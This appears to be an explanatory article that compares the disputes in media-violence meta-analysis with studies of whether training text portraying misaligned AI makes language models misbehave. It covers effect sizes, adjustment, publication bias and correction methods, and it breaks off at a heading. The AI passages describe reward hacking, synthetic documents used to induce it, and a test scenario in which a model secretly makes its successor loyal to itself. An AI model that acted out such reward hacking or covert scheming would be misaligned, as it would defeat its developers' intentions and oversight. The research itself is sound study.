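# What the disputes over media-violence research teach about studies of AI portrayals in training data

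## What are the two fields of research, and what do their numbers mean?

Research on media violence examines whether violent films, television and video games make people more aggressive. Psychologists have studied the question for well over half a century and still disagree, especially about games. A much newer line of research, nearly all of it from 2025 and 2026, examines whether text about dangerous AI makes large language models behave worse. These models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word across enormous collections of text. Some of that text is about AI, and much of the writing about AI describes it going wrong, including novels, film plots, news stories and research papers on how a machine might deceive its makers.

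### Three ways to study violent media

In a laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign people to play a violent or a nonviolent game and measure their aggression after a short period of play. A common measure is the punishment a player chooses to give an opponent, such as a blast of noise. Random assignment should make the two groups alike at the start, so a later difference too large for chance comes from the game. The design can't show whether that difference lasts beyond the day of the experiment. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression*, suspected that most short-term effects come from priming, the brief activation of related thoughts, and they tested people before and after a much longer period of play.

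A cross-sectional survey asks people, at a single point in time, how much violent media they consume and how aggressive they are. It can cover behavior that researchers cannot stage in a laboratory, such as fights at school and shouting at home. But a correlation has several possible explanations. Violent games may make teenagers aggressive, aggressive teenagers may prefer violent games, or boys may both play more violent games and be more aggressive. In *Examining correlates of aggression and mediating effect of psychological distress*, a survey of Lebanese adults, people with more exposure to violent media were more aggressive. The researchers acknowledged that they had not measured every relevant factor and that their design could not establish causes.

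A longitudinal study measures the same people's exposure to media violence and their aggression repeatedly. Researchers can then ask whether exposure now predicts later aggression among people who were equally aggressive to begin with. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression* tracked 259 junior high school students in China over three rounds of questions. Exposure in the first round correlated at .36 with physical aggression in the third, and physical aggression in the first round correlated at .33 with exposure in the third. These raw correlations could reflect influence in either direction, or both. Adjusting for earlier aggression helps with this problem, but it doesn't account for a cause that nobody measured, such as trouble at home.

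Researchers disagree about what the three designs show together. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* reports that surveys find the association, longitudinal studies find that play predicts later aggression, and experiments show that the link is causal. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) pooled the longitudinal studies in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* and concluded that they did not support a substantive long-term link.

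### Aggression and violent crime

Psychologists define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm. This includes a shove, an insult or a blast of noise as well as a stabbing. Violence is extreme aggression, and almost none of the research measures violent crime.

Public debate has often ignored this distinction. In 2015 the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime, as *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* recounts. Journalists and policymakers then cited the APA's resolution as evidence that games cause mass shootings. In 2020, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*, the APA responded that attributing violence to games is "not scientifically sound".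 It still affirmed a small, reliable association with outcomes "such as yelling and pushing", as quoted in Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects*, warned against the opposite mistake of taking the APA's wording as proof that games play no part in violence, since the research leaves that unclear.

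### Effect sizes and what they amount to

An effect size is a number for the strength of a relationship. Surveys usually yield a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. Experiments more naturally yield d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). When the two groups are equal in size, one converts into the other:

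d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For small effects the square root is almost exactly 1, so d is about twice r. Squaring r gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation in aggression goes along with variation in exposure. An r of .20, close to what early reviews of violent-game research reported, gives a d of about 0.4 and an r² of .04, or 4% of the variance. An r of .06 gives a d of about 0.12 and under 0.4% of the variance.

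Shares of variance make almost any effect in psychology look negligible, so it is also useful to compare random pairs of people, one from the group that played the violent game and one from the group that didn't. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the violent-game player will be the more aggressive of the two in about 61% of pairs when d is 0.4 and about 53% when d is 0.12. If the game had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

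The arithmetic doesn't settle how small an effect can be and still matter. Drummond and colleagues said in advance that they would treat anything below r = .10 as failing to support a meaningful effect. One of their reviewers argued for a threshold as low as .04, and another for one as high as .20.

### Standard errors, significance and pooling

A study measures a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a small correlation, it is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of participants, so it is about .10 with 100 people and .01 with 10,000. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, and they call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes zero. Significance therefore depends on the size of the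 study as much as on the size of the effect. An r of .06 is significant among 10,000 people but not among 100, where the interval runs from about −.14 to .25.

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies on one question and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Drummond and colleagues combined 28 samples, with about 21,000 young people in total, and found r = .059, with a 95% confidence interval from .034 to .084. This correlation is highly statistically significant, but it accounts for under 0.4% of the variance, as noted above.

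An average can hide real disagreement among the studies. If all 28 samples had measured the same effect, their results would scatter only about as much as their standard errors predict. A statistic called Q adds up the scatter, and if sampling error were the only source, Q would be near 27, the number of samples minus one. Drummond and colleagues got 74.9. The excess as a share of the total, known as I², is (74.9 − 27) / 74.9, or 64%. So nearly two-thirds of the variation among the results goes beyond chance, and must come from differences in who took part, how researchers measured aggression, or how well they ran the study. Because of this real variation, called heterogeneity, Drummond and colleagues cautioned against treating .059 as the effect in the population at large.

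### Results that go missing

These calculations assume that the pooled studies are a fair sample of all the studies people ran, but often they aren't. Publication bias is the tendency for studies with significant or welcome results to be published more often than others. Page, Sterne and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses*, reviewed the evidence from health research. Investigators in that field have tracked studies from ethics committees and conferences onwards and found that those with positive results were published more often.

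Outcome reporting bias occurs within a single study when researchers measure several outcomes and choose which to report based on the results. Page and colleagues describe a check of 67 trials in five leading medical journals, which found that results were missing for 42% of the outcomes specified in the trials' plans.

"Small-study effects" means that smaller studies report larger effects. Publication bias can produce this pattern. With 100 participants, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant, so if only significant results are published, the published small studies will all show large effects. The pattern can also arise because small studies use weaker methods or recruit people among whom the true effect is larger. Page and colleagues therefore advise against diagnosing publication bias from the pattern.

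Two safeguards against selection appear in both literatures. In preregistration, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before they know the results. In a registered report, a journal accepts the paper based on its plan, before any results exist.

### From training text to a model's behaviour

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast general collection. Midtraining then uses a smaller, selected mix, often rich in code or mathematics. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and judgements about which of two answers is better. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models on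 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), midtrained them on 50 billion more, and began post-training with about two million conversations.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, named the worry about this process in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, an essay he posted under the name TurnTrout on 2 March 2025. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that text about misbehaving AI makes the models trained on it misbehave. "Misaligned" here means acting against what developers and users intend. In the supposed mechanism, a model learns from its training text how different kinds of character tend to act, and developers later instruct it to respond as an AI assistant. The model produces its answers by predicting text, so if the AIs in its training text mostly lie, grab power and resist being shut down, it has learned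 to predict those actions from an AI.

Turner presented this as something to test. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies at small scale before a large laboratory tried them. He still called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

A test has to change what a model reads about AI and as little else as possible. Researchers can filter such text out, or they can add synthetic documents, which are model-written texts that resemble ordinary training material and are meant to instil a belief or expectation. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that added synthetic documents. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of success while ignoring what the user wanted. One set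 of documents described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, the other described Claude as never doing it, and neither contained a demonstration. If models trained on the two sets behaved differently, description alone was enough to cause the difference.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that training on synthetic documents often, but not always, gives a model a genuine belief. When an experiment finds no effect, then, the portrayal may not matter, or the model may not have absorbed it. Developers also use such documents for constructive purposes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts discussing the specification of how they should behave. This changed the values the models learned from later training.

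### What a misalignment rate measures

An AI-portrayal effect is a change in a model's behaviour caused by how its training text depicts AI systems. Researchers mostly measure it with the misalignment rate, the share of test questions or scenarios in which a model picks or performs the action its evaluators count as misaligned. Tice and colleagues used 4,174 questions with two possible answers each, so a model that answered at random would have a misalignment rate of 50%. In one question, the model is in charge of designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values while appearing faithful.

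A misalignment rate is a different measure from a correlation, but the gap between two rates can be converted into one. When Tice and colleagues added text about misaligned AI to the training data, the rate rose from 45% to 51% on questions that the text had been written to match. If every answer is treated as a separate observation, that gap is an r of about .06, the same figure as in the longitudinal game studies. The resemblance is superficial, because the observations in the game studies are thousands of people, each with a different history, while those in the AI experiment are thousands of questions put to one model trained with the extra text and one trained without it.

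The error bars need the same care. Those of Tice and colleagues show how much the rate varied across eight versions of the prompt, which differed in minor wording and in the order of the two answers. They don't show how much the rate depends on the training seed, which sets the random starting point and data order of a training run. Two runs that differ only in seed will differ somewhat by chance, much as two samples of people do, and measuring that difference requires training the model more than once. This is expensive, because each run takes about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Hu and colleagues drew error bars of roughly one standard error, half the width of the 95% intervals that psychologists usually report.

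### Why compare them

Both fields study the effects of depictions amid public alarm, one over school shootings and the other over machines that imitate film villains. Researchers in both can also choose from many outcomes to measure. Kühn and colleagues tested aggression, empathy, sexist attitudes, impulsivity and mental health, among other things. Hu and colleagues looked at exaggeration in written tasks, flattery of a user's political views, tampering with the code that grades a program, and deception. With so many measures, some will change by chance, and someone who expects harm (or expects none) can find a result that supports their view.

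The two fields may share the way evidence accumulates after the studies are done, that is, which results reach readers and how far their average can be from the truth. This comparison doesn't require people and models to learn alike. In one respect the AI researchers are much better off, because a laboratory with enough money can train the same model twice on different text, whereas nobody can raise the same child twice, once with violent games and once without.

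## Why did reviews of the same violent-media studies reach opposite conclusions?

*Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 longitudinal studies with more than 17,000 young people and found an average effect of .078 after adjusting for every other influence the studies had measured. Two years later, Drummond and colleagues published an average of .059, based mostly on the same studies. The 95% confidence intervals, .053 to .102 and .034 to .084, overlap for more than half their length. Yet Jay Hull said in Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018) that violent play was clearly associated with later increases in physical aggression, while Drummond and colleagues concluded the opposite.

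So part of the dispute is about how to interpret a small number. Earlier reviewers' numbers also differed by a factor of about three, and much of that gap comes from decisions about which studies to include and which figure to take from each.

### The reviews in order

Research on television violence came first. In 1994 Haejung Paik and George Comstock pooled 217 studies and found an average correlation of .31 between television violence and aggressive and antisocial behaviour. Later estimates were often lower. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes*, a 2022 systematic review, puts the usual figure for television violence at about .21 and describes the meta-analyses as fairly consistent.

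The psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman did the same for video games in 2001. They had only 33 independent tests of aggressive behaviour, with 3,033 participants. The average effect was .19, with almost no difference between experiments (.18) and other studies (.19), and they called violent games a public-health threat to children. *The Effects of Violent Video Games on Aggression* (Sherry, 2001) found a smaller effect for games than earlier reviewers had found for television.

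By 2010, reviewers had far more data to pool. In *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior*, Anderson, Ihori and colleagues (2010) combined 381 estimates from 130,296 participants in Western countries and Japan, and called violent games a causal risk factor for aggression. In *Video games do affect social outcomes*, Greitemeyer and Mügge (2014) agreed, and added that games in which players help one another have the opposite effect.

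Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University who had criticised this research for years, restricted his own review to children and adolescents. In *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children* (2015), he found an average effect size of .06 for aggression and called the influence of games minimal. He also wrote the 2020 review with two co-authors.

| Review | What it pooled | Average effect on aggression | Authors' conclusion |
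|---|---|---|---|
| Paik and Comstock, 1994 | 217 studies of television violence | r = .31 | Television violence increases aggression |
| Anderson and Bushman, 2001 | 33 tests, 3,033 people | r = .19 | Games increase aggression and threaten public health |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2010 | 381 estimates, 130,296 people, several outcomes | r about .2 | Games are a causal risk factor |
| Greitemeyer and Mügge, 2014 | 98 studies, 36,965 people, violent and prosocial games | Significant increase | Games cause short- and long-term effects |
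| Ferguson, 2015 | 101 studies of children and adolescents, several outcomes | r = .06 | Minimal influence |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2018 | 24 longitudinal studies, over 17,000 people | about .11 adjusted for earlier aggression, .08 with all covariates | Games predict later physical aggression |
| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | 28 longitudinal samples, about 21,000 people | .059 | No substantive long-term link |

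The effects from 2015 onwards are adjusted for other measured factors, called covariates. Most are standardised regression coefficients, which give the difference in aggression, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more violent play among people with the same covariate values. For effects this small, researchers tend to treat these coefficients as correlations, although the two are not identical.

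### What adjustment does to a correlation

A hypothetical survey shows how much adjustment can matter. Suppose researchers question the same teenagers two years running, and playing violent games in the first year correlates at .20 with aggression in each year. Being a boy correlates at .40 with playing violent games and at .20 with aggression in each year. Aggression is fairly stable, with a correlation of .50 between the two years.

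Even if games did nothing at all, the difference between boys and girls would produce a correlation of .40 × .20 = .08 between play and aggression. A partial correlation subtracts this amount and rescales the rest:

(.20 − .40 × .20) / √((1 − .40²)(1 − .20²)) = .12 / .90 = .13

The same formula can then remove earlier aggression. Among teenagers of the same sex, violent play correlates at .134 with aggression in each year, and the two years' aggression scores correlate at .479:

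(.134 − .134 × .479) / √((1 − .134²)(1 − .479²)) = .070 / .870 = .08

In the same data, adjustment lowers the correlation from .20 to .08 and the share of variance explained from 4% to about 0.6%. Reviewers who use raw correlations from studies like this one will report something near the 2010 figure, while those who use adjusted correlations will report something near the 2015 to 2020 figures.

Researchers who believe that games do harm object that the second adjustment overcontrols, removing part of the effect they are trying to measure. A boy who enters the survey at 14 may have been playing shooting games since he was eight. If those six years made him more aggressive, his first score already includes that effect, and adjusting for the score removes it, leaving only the change over one more year. Other covariates raise the same problem. In Anderson and Bushman's 2001 theory, a child who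 becomes more aggressive also ends up with different friends and different treatment at school, so adjusting for peers could remove some of the games' effect too.

Relying on unadjusted correlations can just as easily cause the opposite error. *Violent Video Games and Physical Aggression* (Breuer, Vogelgesang and colleagues, 2015), a one-year study of 276 German players aged 14 to 21, reported evidence of selection, with aggressive adolescents choosing violent games. Where that happens, an unadjusted correlation partly reflects aggression that was there before the gaming. If participants have already played for years when a survey begins, the first round can't show how much of the early correlation came from games and how much from selection. The raw figure is then likely to be too high, and the adjusted one may be too low.

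Adjusting for sex is much easier to justify. Games don't change a child's sex, so comparing boys with boys and girls with girls doesn't remove a real effect of games. In the invented survey, this adjustment alone removes a third of the correlation. There seems to be no good reason to prefer a raw figure that mixes the sexes.

None of this applies to randomised experiments, so if the true effect is close to zero, something else must explain their average effect of .18 in the 2001 review.

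### Which studies and which measures count

In 2010, Anderson and colleagues set stricter quality standards than earlier reviewers had and separated out the studies that met what they called best practices. Roughly, they asked whether a study's games and its measure of aggression suited the hypothesis. A survey that recorded total hours of play, for instance, is a poor test of the effect of violent content. The 2001 data gave some support for this, since aggression correlated at .26 with time spent on violent games and at .16 with time spent on games of any kind. The studies that passed in 2010 showed larger effects than the ones that failed, and Anderson and colleagues took this as a sign that poor methods had made the effect look smaller than it was.

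Drummond and colleagues also scored studies for best practices and found the reverse. They gave a point for each of six features:

- a standardised measure of aggression, which leaves researchers no room to change how they score it;
- ratings of game violence from someone other than the player;
- a measure validated against clinical outcomes such as conduct disorder or arrest;
- more than one informant, such as a parent as well as the child;
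- adjustment for at least sex and earlier aggression;
- preregistration.

Studies with higher scores tended to have smaller effects. In an exploratory analysis, the studies with more of these features had an average effect of .012, with an interval from −.010 to .034.

Both lists contain sensible items, but they guard against different mistakes. The 2010 criteria mostly protect against missing a real effect, because a badly chosen game or measure tends to make one harder to detect. The 2020 criteria mostly protect against finding an effect that isn't there, by limiting researchers' freedom to pick a favourable score. They may also make small effects easier to miss, since a questionnaire designed to identify seriously disturbed children could easily fail to detect a slight increase in shoving. Readers therefore learn very little from the claim that "the better studies" show more, or less,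 unless they know which criteria were used to choose those studies.

Results also depend heavily on which outcomes are counted. Among the 2001 experiments, the average effect was .41 in the five that measured aggression against an object and .14 in the 18 that measured aggression against a person. Greitemeyer and Mügge counted aggression-related variables as well as aggression. Prescott and colleagues accepted only overt physical aggression, partly because critics had complained that researchers were measuring hostile thoughts and words when the public was worried about hitting.

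Ferguson left out adults because politicians and parents ask about children, while most of the participants in this research had been college students. But age by itself probably explains little of the gap between reviews. Anderson and Bushman found no significant difference between students and younger people, and Drummond and colleagues found none by age within their samples. Leaving out students matters more because it changes the mix of study designs. Students are the usual participants in laboratory experiments, so a review of children will probably contain a larger share of surveys, where adjusting for other variables can shrink the estimate.

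Reviewers include unpublished studies to offset publication bias. Anderson and Bushman did so and found no significant difference between published and unpublished work. But how well this offsets the bias depends on how reviewers find the unpublished studies. A researcher who asks for them will hear mostly from colleagues, who may share the researcher's views and methods, and there is no complete register of abandoned studies to check the collection against.

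### The exchange of 2010

In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Ferguson and Kilburn (2010) criticized the review that Anderson and colleagues published in the same issue of *Psychological Bulletin*. They thought its unpublished studies were a biased sample and its best-practices coding was unreliable. They also objected that many of the included measures had little to do with serious aggression, and that Anderson and colleagues had concentrated on raw correlations when better-controlled estimates were available. They believed all these faults would inflate the estimate, yet it was still only .15. Techdirt quoted their complaint that psychologists had lost the ability to put weak effects into perspective.

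Bushman, Hannah Rothstein and Anderson replied in "Much Ado About Something". Big Think's *Less Like Poison, More Like Peanut Butter* reported a defence against the charge that the effects are weak, which was that social psychologists most commonly observe effects of this size. This describes the field accurately, but it doesn't help much here, because if selective publication or flexible analysis inflates results across social psychology, a typical result is no more reliable than the rest.

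L. Rowell Huesmann, a University of Michigan psychologist who had studied television violence for decades, contributed a commentary. He said the new review was nailing the coffin shut on doubts that violent games stimulate aggression. Anderson, at least in public, was modest about the size of the effect. His team had "never said it's a huge effect", he said in remarks carried by Crosswalk, and some known risk factors for violence were bigger than media violence and some smaller. These positions are compatible, since a researcher can be certain that an effect exists and think it modest, but Ferguson and Kilburn disputed both.

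### The exchange of 2015

Five years later, two of the authors Ferguson had criticised were among those who attacked his own review. The journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science* printed five comments beside it.

The harshest criticism of Ferguson's review was Rothstein and Bushman's *Methodological and Reporting Errors in Meta-Analytic Reviews Make Other Meta-Analysts Angry* (2015). They pointed out that Ferguson had coded the studies alone, so nobody could check how reliable his coding was. He had also pooled partial correlations as if they were raw ones, which can misstate their precision, and had adjusted for different variables in different studies without reporting which. They rejected his method of detecting publication bias as idiosyncratic, denied that any correction for publication bias exists, and concluded that no journal should have accepted the review.

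The complaint about mixed adjustments is serious. If one coefficient is adjusted only for sex and another for sex, family conflict and violent friends, their average doesn't estimate any single well-defined quantity. The complaint about precision is less serious for true partial correlations. With 300 participants, adjusting for five covariates changes the usual standard error by less than 1%. The standard errors of regression coefficients can change more, especially when the covariates are closely related to violent play.

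Patti Valkenburg, a media researcher, also thought the use of adjusted effects was unjustified on both theoretical and methodological grounds. In *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015), she compared Ferguson's figures with the larger ones in earlier reviews of the same topics and described a debate dominated by two opposed camps. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Researchers Delve Into Data on Video Games and Aggression in Kids*, Douglas Gentile, a developmental psychologist at Iowa State, accused Ferguson of glossing over inconsistencies in his own case by sowing doubt about the research.

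The other two comments drew opposite conclusions from the same small effect sizes. *Video Games Do Indeed Influence Children and Adolescents' Aggression, Prosocial Behavior* (2015), by Paul Boxer, Christopher Groves and Meagan Docherty, argues that Ferguson's results support a link between video games and poor outcomes despite his weak methods. *Finding the Middle Ground in Violent Video Game Research* (2015), by Patrick Markey, treats those results as convincing evidence of almost no effect.

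Ferguson (2015), in *Pay No Attention to That Data Behind the Curtain*, answered that adjusted coefficients are sometimes suitable for pooling and raw correlations sometimes aren't, so a reviewer has to judge case by case. He presented data to show that his coefficients had not distorted the results. A 2016 reanalysis, *Angry Birds, Angry Children, and Angry Meta-Analysts*, defends pooling partial correlations as long as the adjustments represent similar things. Using standardised outcomes and a different statistical model, it reports estimates of .055 for violent games, with an interval from .019 to .091, and .062 for games in general.

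That result counters the suspicion that Ferguson's arithmetic produced his small average. It can't settle the argument about overcontrol, because the reanalysis also starts from adjusted figures. The reanalysis also found that games of all kinds had about the same association with aggression as violent ones, which complicates the case for blaming violent content.

Drummond and colleagues applied some lessons from this dispute in their 2020 review. They preregistered their plan, and two of them extracted the effect sizes, with almost perfect agreement (a reliability of .97). They also reported problems with the data in the 2018 review by Prescott and colleagues. Some effects appeared higher than in the original studies, others differed from the figures that the original researchers supplied on request, and in one case the data no longer existed. They acknowledged that Prescott and colleagues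 might have obtained special analyses that were hard to replicate. Drummond and colleagues also coded whether each study cited any work that contradicted its own hypothesis. Studies that cited none had an average effect of .114, compared with .032 for the rest. This may mean that researchers' expectations influence their results, but researchers who found large effects may also have felt less need to discuss opposing work.

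### Does an effect below .10 matter?

Now that the adjusted estimates are between about .05 and .11, the argument has moved to whether such effects deserve attention. Those who think they do often draw comparisons with medical effects. Anderson and Bushman likened their estimate of .19 to the effect of condom use on HIV infection. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, a 2003 review with Anderson as lead author, compares correlations of .13 to .32 with medical effects such as aspirin's effect on heart attacks.

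The aspirin figure comes from a US trial in which about 22,000 doctors took either aspirin or a placebo. Of those on aspirin, 104 had a heart attack, compared with 189 of those on the placebo. The correlation is only about .03, yet aspirin cut heart attacks by 45%. The comparison is of limited help because a correlation with a rare yes-or-no outcome is small even when the treatment works well. If half the placebo group had suffered heart attacks and aspirin had prevented the same proportion, the correlation would have been about .23. Aggression scores on a continuous scale aren't subject to this effect, so an r of .03 for a questionnaire isn't equivalent to an r of .03 for aspirin.

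In Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression*, Hull gave an example from his own research on children whom no teacher had sent to the principal's office for fighting in the previous month. Over the next eight months, 4.8% of those who rarely played violent games were sent there at least once, compared with 9% of frequent players. In the same article, Ferguson dismissed the 2018 result as essentially meaningless because an effect of .08 explains under 1% of the variation in aggression. These descriptions are consistent, since a gap between 4.8% and 9% is a correlation of .083 if the groups of rare and frequent players are equal in size. The same effect sounds much larger when reported as a near doubling of risk than as a share of variance.

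The argument from millions of players is similar. If a million children play violent games, the games raise each child's aggression by 0.12 standard deviations (an r of .06), and scores follow a bell curve, then the number of children more than two standard deviations above the original average rises from about 23,000 to about 30,000. In 2012, Gentile and Bushman stressed that no single factor can predict violent behaviour and that media violence is best seen as one risk among several, so a small effect may matter most for a child who already has other problems.

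Valkenburg's objection to averages supports part of this. Children can react differently to the same content, and an average effect of 0.12 standard deviations could come from a quarter of children having an effect of 0.48 and the rest having none. But the average alone can't show that such a group exists. Researchers have to identify the susceptible children, preferably by stating in advance who they are, and then find the larger effect in them.

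All these calculations assume that games cause all of the small effect. Drummond and colleagues set their threshold at .10 largely because they doubt this. An unmeasured influence, such as a chaotic home, would produce a correlation of .06 by itself if it correlated at .25 with both violent play and aggression. Teenagers who exaggerate on every question, including those about their games and their fights, might also produce one that size. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise without removing such errors. Drummond and colleagues also noted that most of the 10 to 12 preregistered studies of violent games done by then had found no effect. If harm builds up over years, longer studies should show larger effects, but the longer studies in their analysis showed slightly smaller effects.

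A cut-off at .10 is still a crude way to express the worry, because a real effect of .05 may be worth preventing if prevention is cheap, while a spurious effect of .15 gives no reason to act. Doctors could act on aspirin's .03 because patients were randomly assigned to take the pill. No longitudinal study of games has random assignment, so the causal claim depends heavily on the laboratory experiments. Those experiments gave averages close to .2, but how far that figure can be trusted depends on how many other experiments went unpublished.

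## How does selective publication inflate an effect, and can statistics undo it?

The laboratory experiments in Anderson and Bushman's 2001 review had an average correlation of .18, equivalent to a d of about 0.37. A much smaller true effect could have produced that published average if journals had rejected the experiments that found no significant effect.

### A worked example

Suppose the true effect is d = 0.10, and journals publish an experiment only if its result is in the predicted direction and has a two-sided p-value below .05. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the game had no effect.

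With 20 people per group, the standard error of d is about √(2/20), or 0.32. A result has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 0.62, to be published. Only about 5% of such experiments pass that threshold, mostly because the people who played the violent game happened to be unusually aggressive or the others unusually mild. The published results average 0.75, more than seven times the true effect. The threshold is lower for larger experiments, so their published results depend less on chance and overstate the effect less.

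| People per group | Standard error | Smallest publishable result | Share of experiments published | Average published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 11% | 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 35% | 0.17 |

The averages come from a standard formula, in which δ is the true effect and SE the standard error:

average published result = δ + SE × λ(1.96 − δ/SE)

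The function λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is the height of the bell curve at a point divided by the area beyond that point. If the true effect is zero, λ is 2.34 whatever the size of the study, and the average published result of experiments with 20 people per group is 0.74. The average is almost the same, 0.75, when the effect is real, so readers can barely distinguish a small effect from none using small published studies alone.

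A funnel plot shows the pattern by plotting each study's result on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. If journals publish everything, the points form a symmetrical upside-down funnel around the true effect. In the example, the left side is missing. Most of the missing points would have been near the bottom, so the remaining points shift to the right as studies get smaller, which is called a small-study effect.

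### Fail-safe N

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed asking how many unpublished studies with null results it would take to cancel a published finding. Dividing each study's result by its standard error gives a z-score. If there are k published studies, the answer, now called the fail-safe N, is

N = (sum of z)² / 1.645² − k

where 1.645 is the one-sided 5% threshold. Rosenthal suggested that a finding was secure if N exceeded 5k + 10.

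Suppose that violent games have no effect and that researchers run 400 small experiments. By chance, about 10 will be significant in the predicted direction, with an average z of 2.34. If only those 10 are published, the fail-safe N is about 192, far above Rosenthal's threshold of 60, so the nonexistent effect passes the test. Yet 390 experiments are unpublished, about twice the number supposedly needed to make the combined result nonsignificant.

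The formula also assumes that the missing studies average zero, but when journals select the highest results for publication, the missing ones average slightly less than zero. In this example, about 100 of them would be enough to cancel the finding. Even a correct count wouldn't measure the size of the effect.

### Egger's regression and the innocent causes of asymmetry

Egger's regression, introduced by Matthias Egger and colleagues in 1997, tests whether a funnel plot is lopsided. It fits a line through the studies, giving the precise ones more weight:

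result = b₀ + b₁ × SE

In a symmetrical funnel, the slope b₁ is zero. A line through the smallest and largest experiments in the table has a slope of 2.31.

The test needs a fair number of studies of clearly different sizes. *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine* notes that the median meta-analysis in the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews, had only three effect sizes. Because the test often misses real asymmetry, some researchers use a looser criterion. *Sorting the mind*, the plan for a review of nerve stimulation, sets it at p < .10.

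Like any small-study effect, a significant slope can have causes other than publication bias. Small laboratory studies may use a stronger manipulation than large ones, with a more violent game, a longer session or closer supervision. Researchers who expect a large effect may also recruit fewer people, since they need fewer to detect it. Suppose experiments with 20 people per group use an intense game with a true effect of 0.50, those with 500 per group use a mild game with a true effect of 0.10, and journals publish every result. The fitted line then has a slope of 1.58 and reaches an effect of zero where the standard error is zero. An analyst who attributed the slope to publication bias would wrongly conclude that neither game had any effect.

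Schimmack (2026) considers this confusion especially likely in heterogeneous literatures, where sample size may correlate with differences in participants, procedures and measures (*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*). According to *Z-Curve Plot* (2025), most reviewers still rely on funnel plots and Egger's test, and then report an uncorrected average.

### Trim-and-fill

Trim-and-fill, the most popular correction, is designed to restore the funnel's symmetry. It estimates how many studies are missing from the left, removes that number of the most extreme studies from the right, and recalculates the centre. These steps repeat until the estimated number of missing studies stops changing. The method then puts the removed studies back, adds a mirror image of each on the left, and averages the whole set.

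Trim-and-fill assumes that the missing studies are those with the lowest results. In the worked example, they are all the nonsignificant ones, including many with results close to the true effect. If every published experiment had 20 people per group, every result would exceed 0.62, and so would the centre, which is an average of some of those results. Adding mirror images around that centre can't lower it, so trim-and-fill could never bring the estimate below 0.62, let alone down to 0.10.

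Trim-and-fill can also go wrong when true effects differ between studies, because it can wrongly treat studies with large true effects as evidence that others are missing. *Sorting the mind* dropped the method from its main analysis for this reason.

### PET and PEESE

The precision-effect test, or PET, uses the same line as Egger's regression, but analysts read off the intercept b₀ instead of the slope. The intercept is the predicted result of a study with a standard error of zero, which would be infinitely large and immune to selection. For the smallest and largest experiments in the table,

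b₁ = (0.752 − 0.167) / (0.316 − 0.063) = 2.31

b₀ = 0.167 − 2.31 × 0.063 = 0.02

PET has removed most of the real effect along with the exaggeration. The formula for the average published result shows why. If the true effect is zero, λ is constant, so the averages lie on a straight line through zero and PET is exactly right. If the effect is real, large studies depend less on luck to get published, so λ falls from 2.06 with 20 people per group to 1.05 with 500. The averages then follow a curve that levels off at 0.10, and PET's straight line overcorrects, giving an estimate below 0.10.

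PEESE, the precision-effect estimate with standard error, replaces SE with SE² to allow for the curve. Its intercept here is 0.14, so one method's estimate is too high and the other's is too low.

Analysts commonly combine PET and PEESE, as *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* explains. If PET's intercept is significantly above zero, at a lenient 10% level, they report the PEESE estimate. Otherwise, they report the PET estimate. With only a few studies, a PET intercept of 0.02 won't be significant, so they would report 0.02 and probably conclude that there was no effect.

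The estimates can also be very unstable. In *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) applied PET to nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed to have found precognition, the ability to sense future events. PET's estimate was −0.18, significantly below zero, which would mean that people sense the future worse than chance, while PEESE's was 0.02. Problems like this are most likely when there are ten studies or fewer, when all of them are small, or when the true effects differ greatly.

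### P-curve and p-uniform

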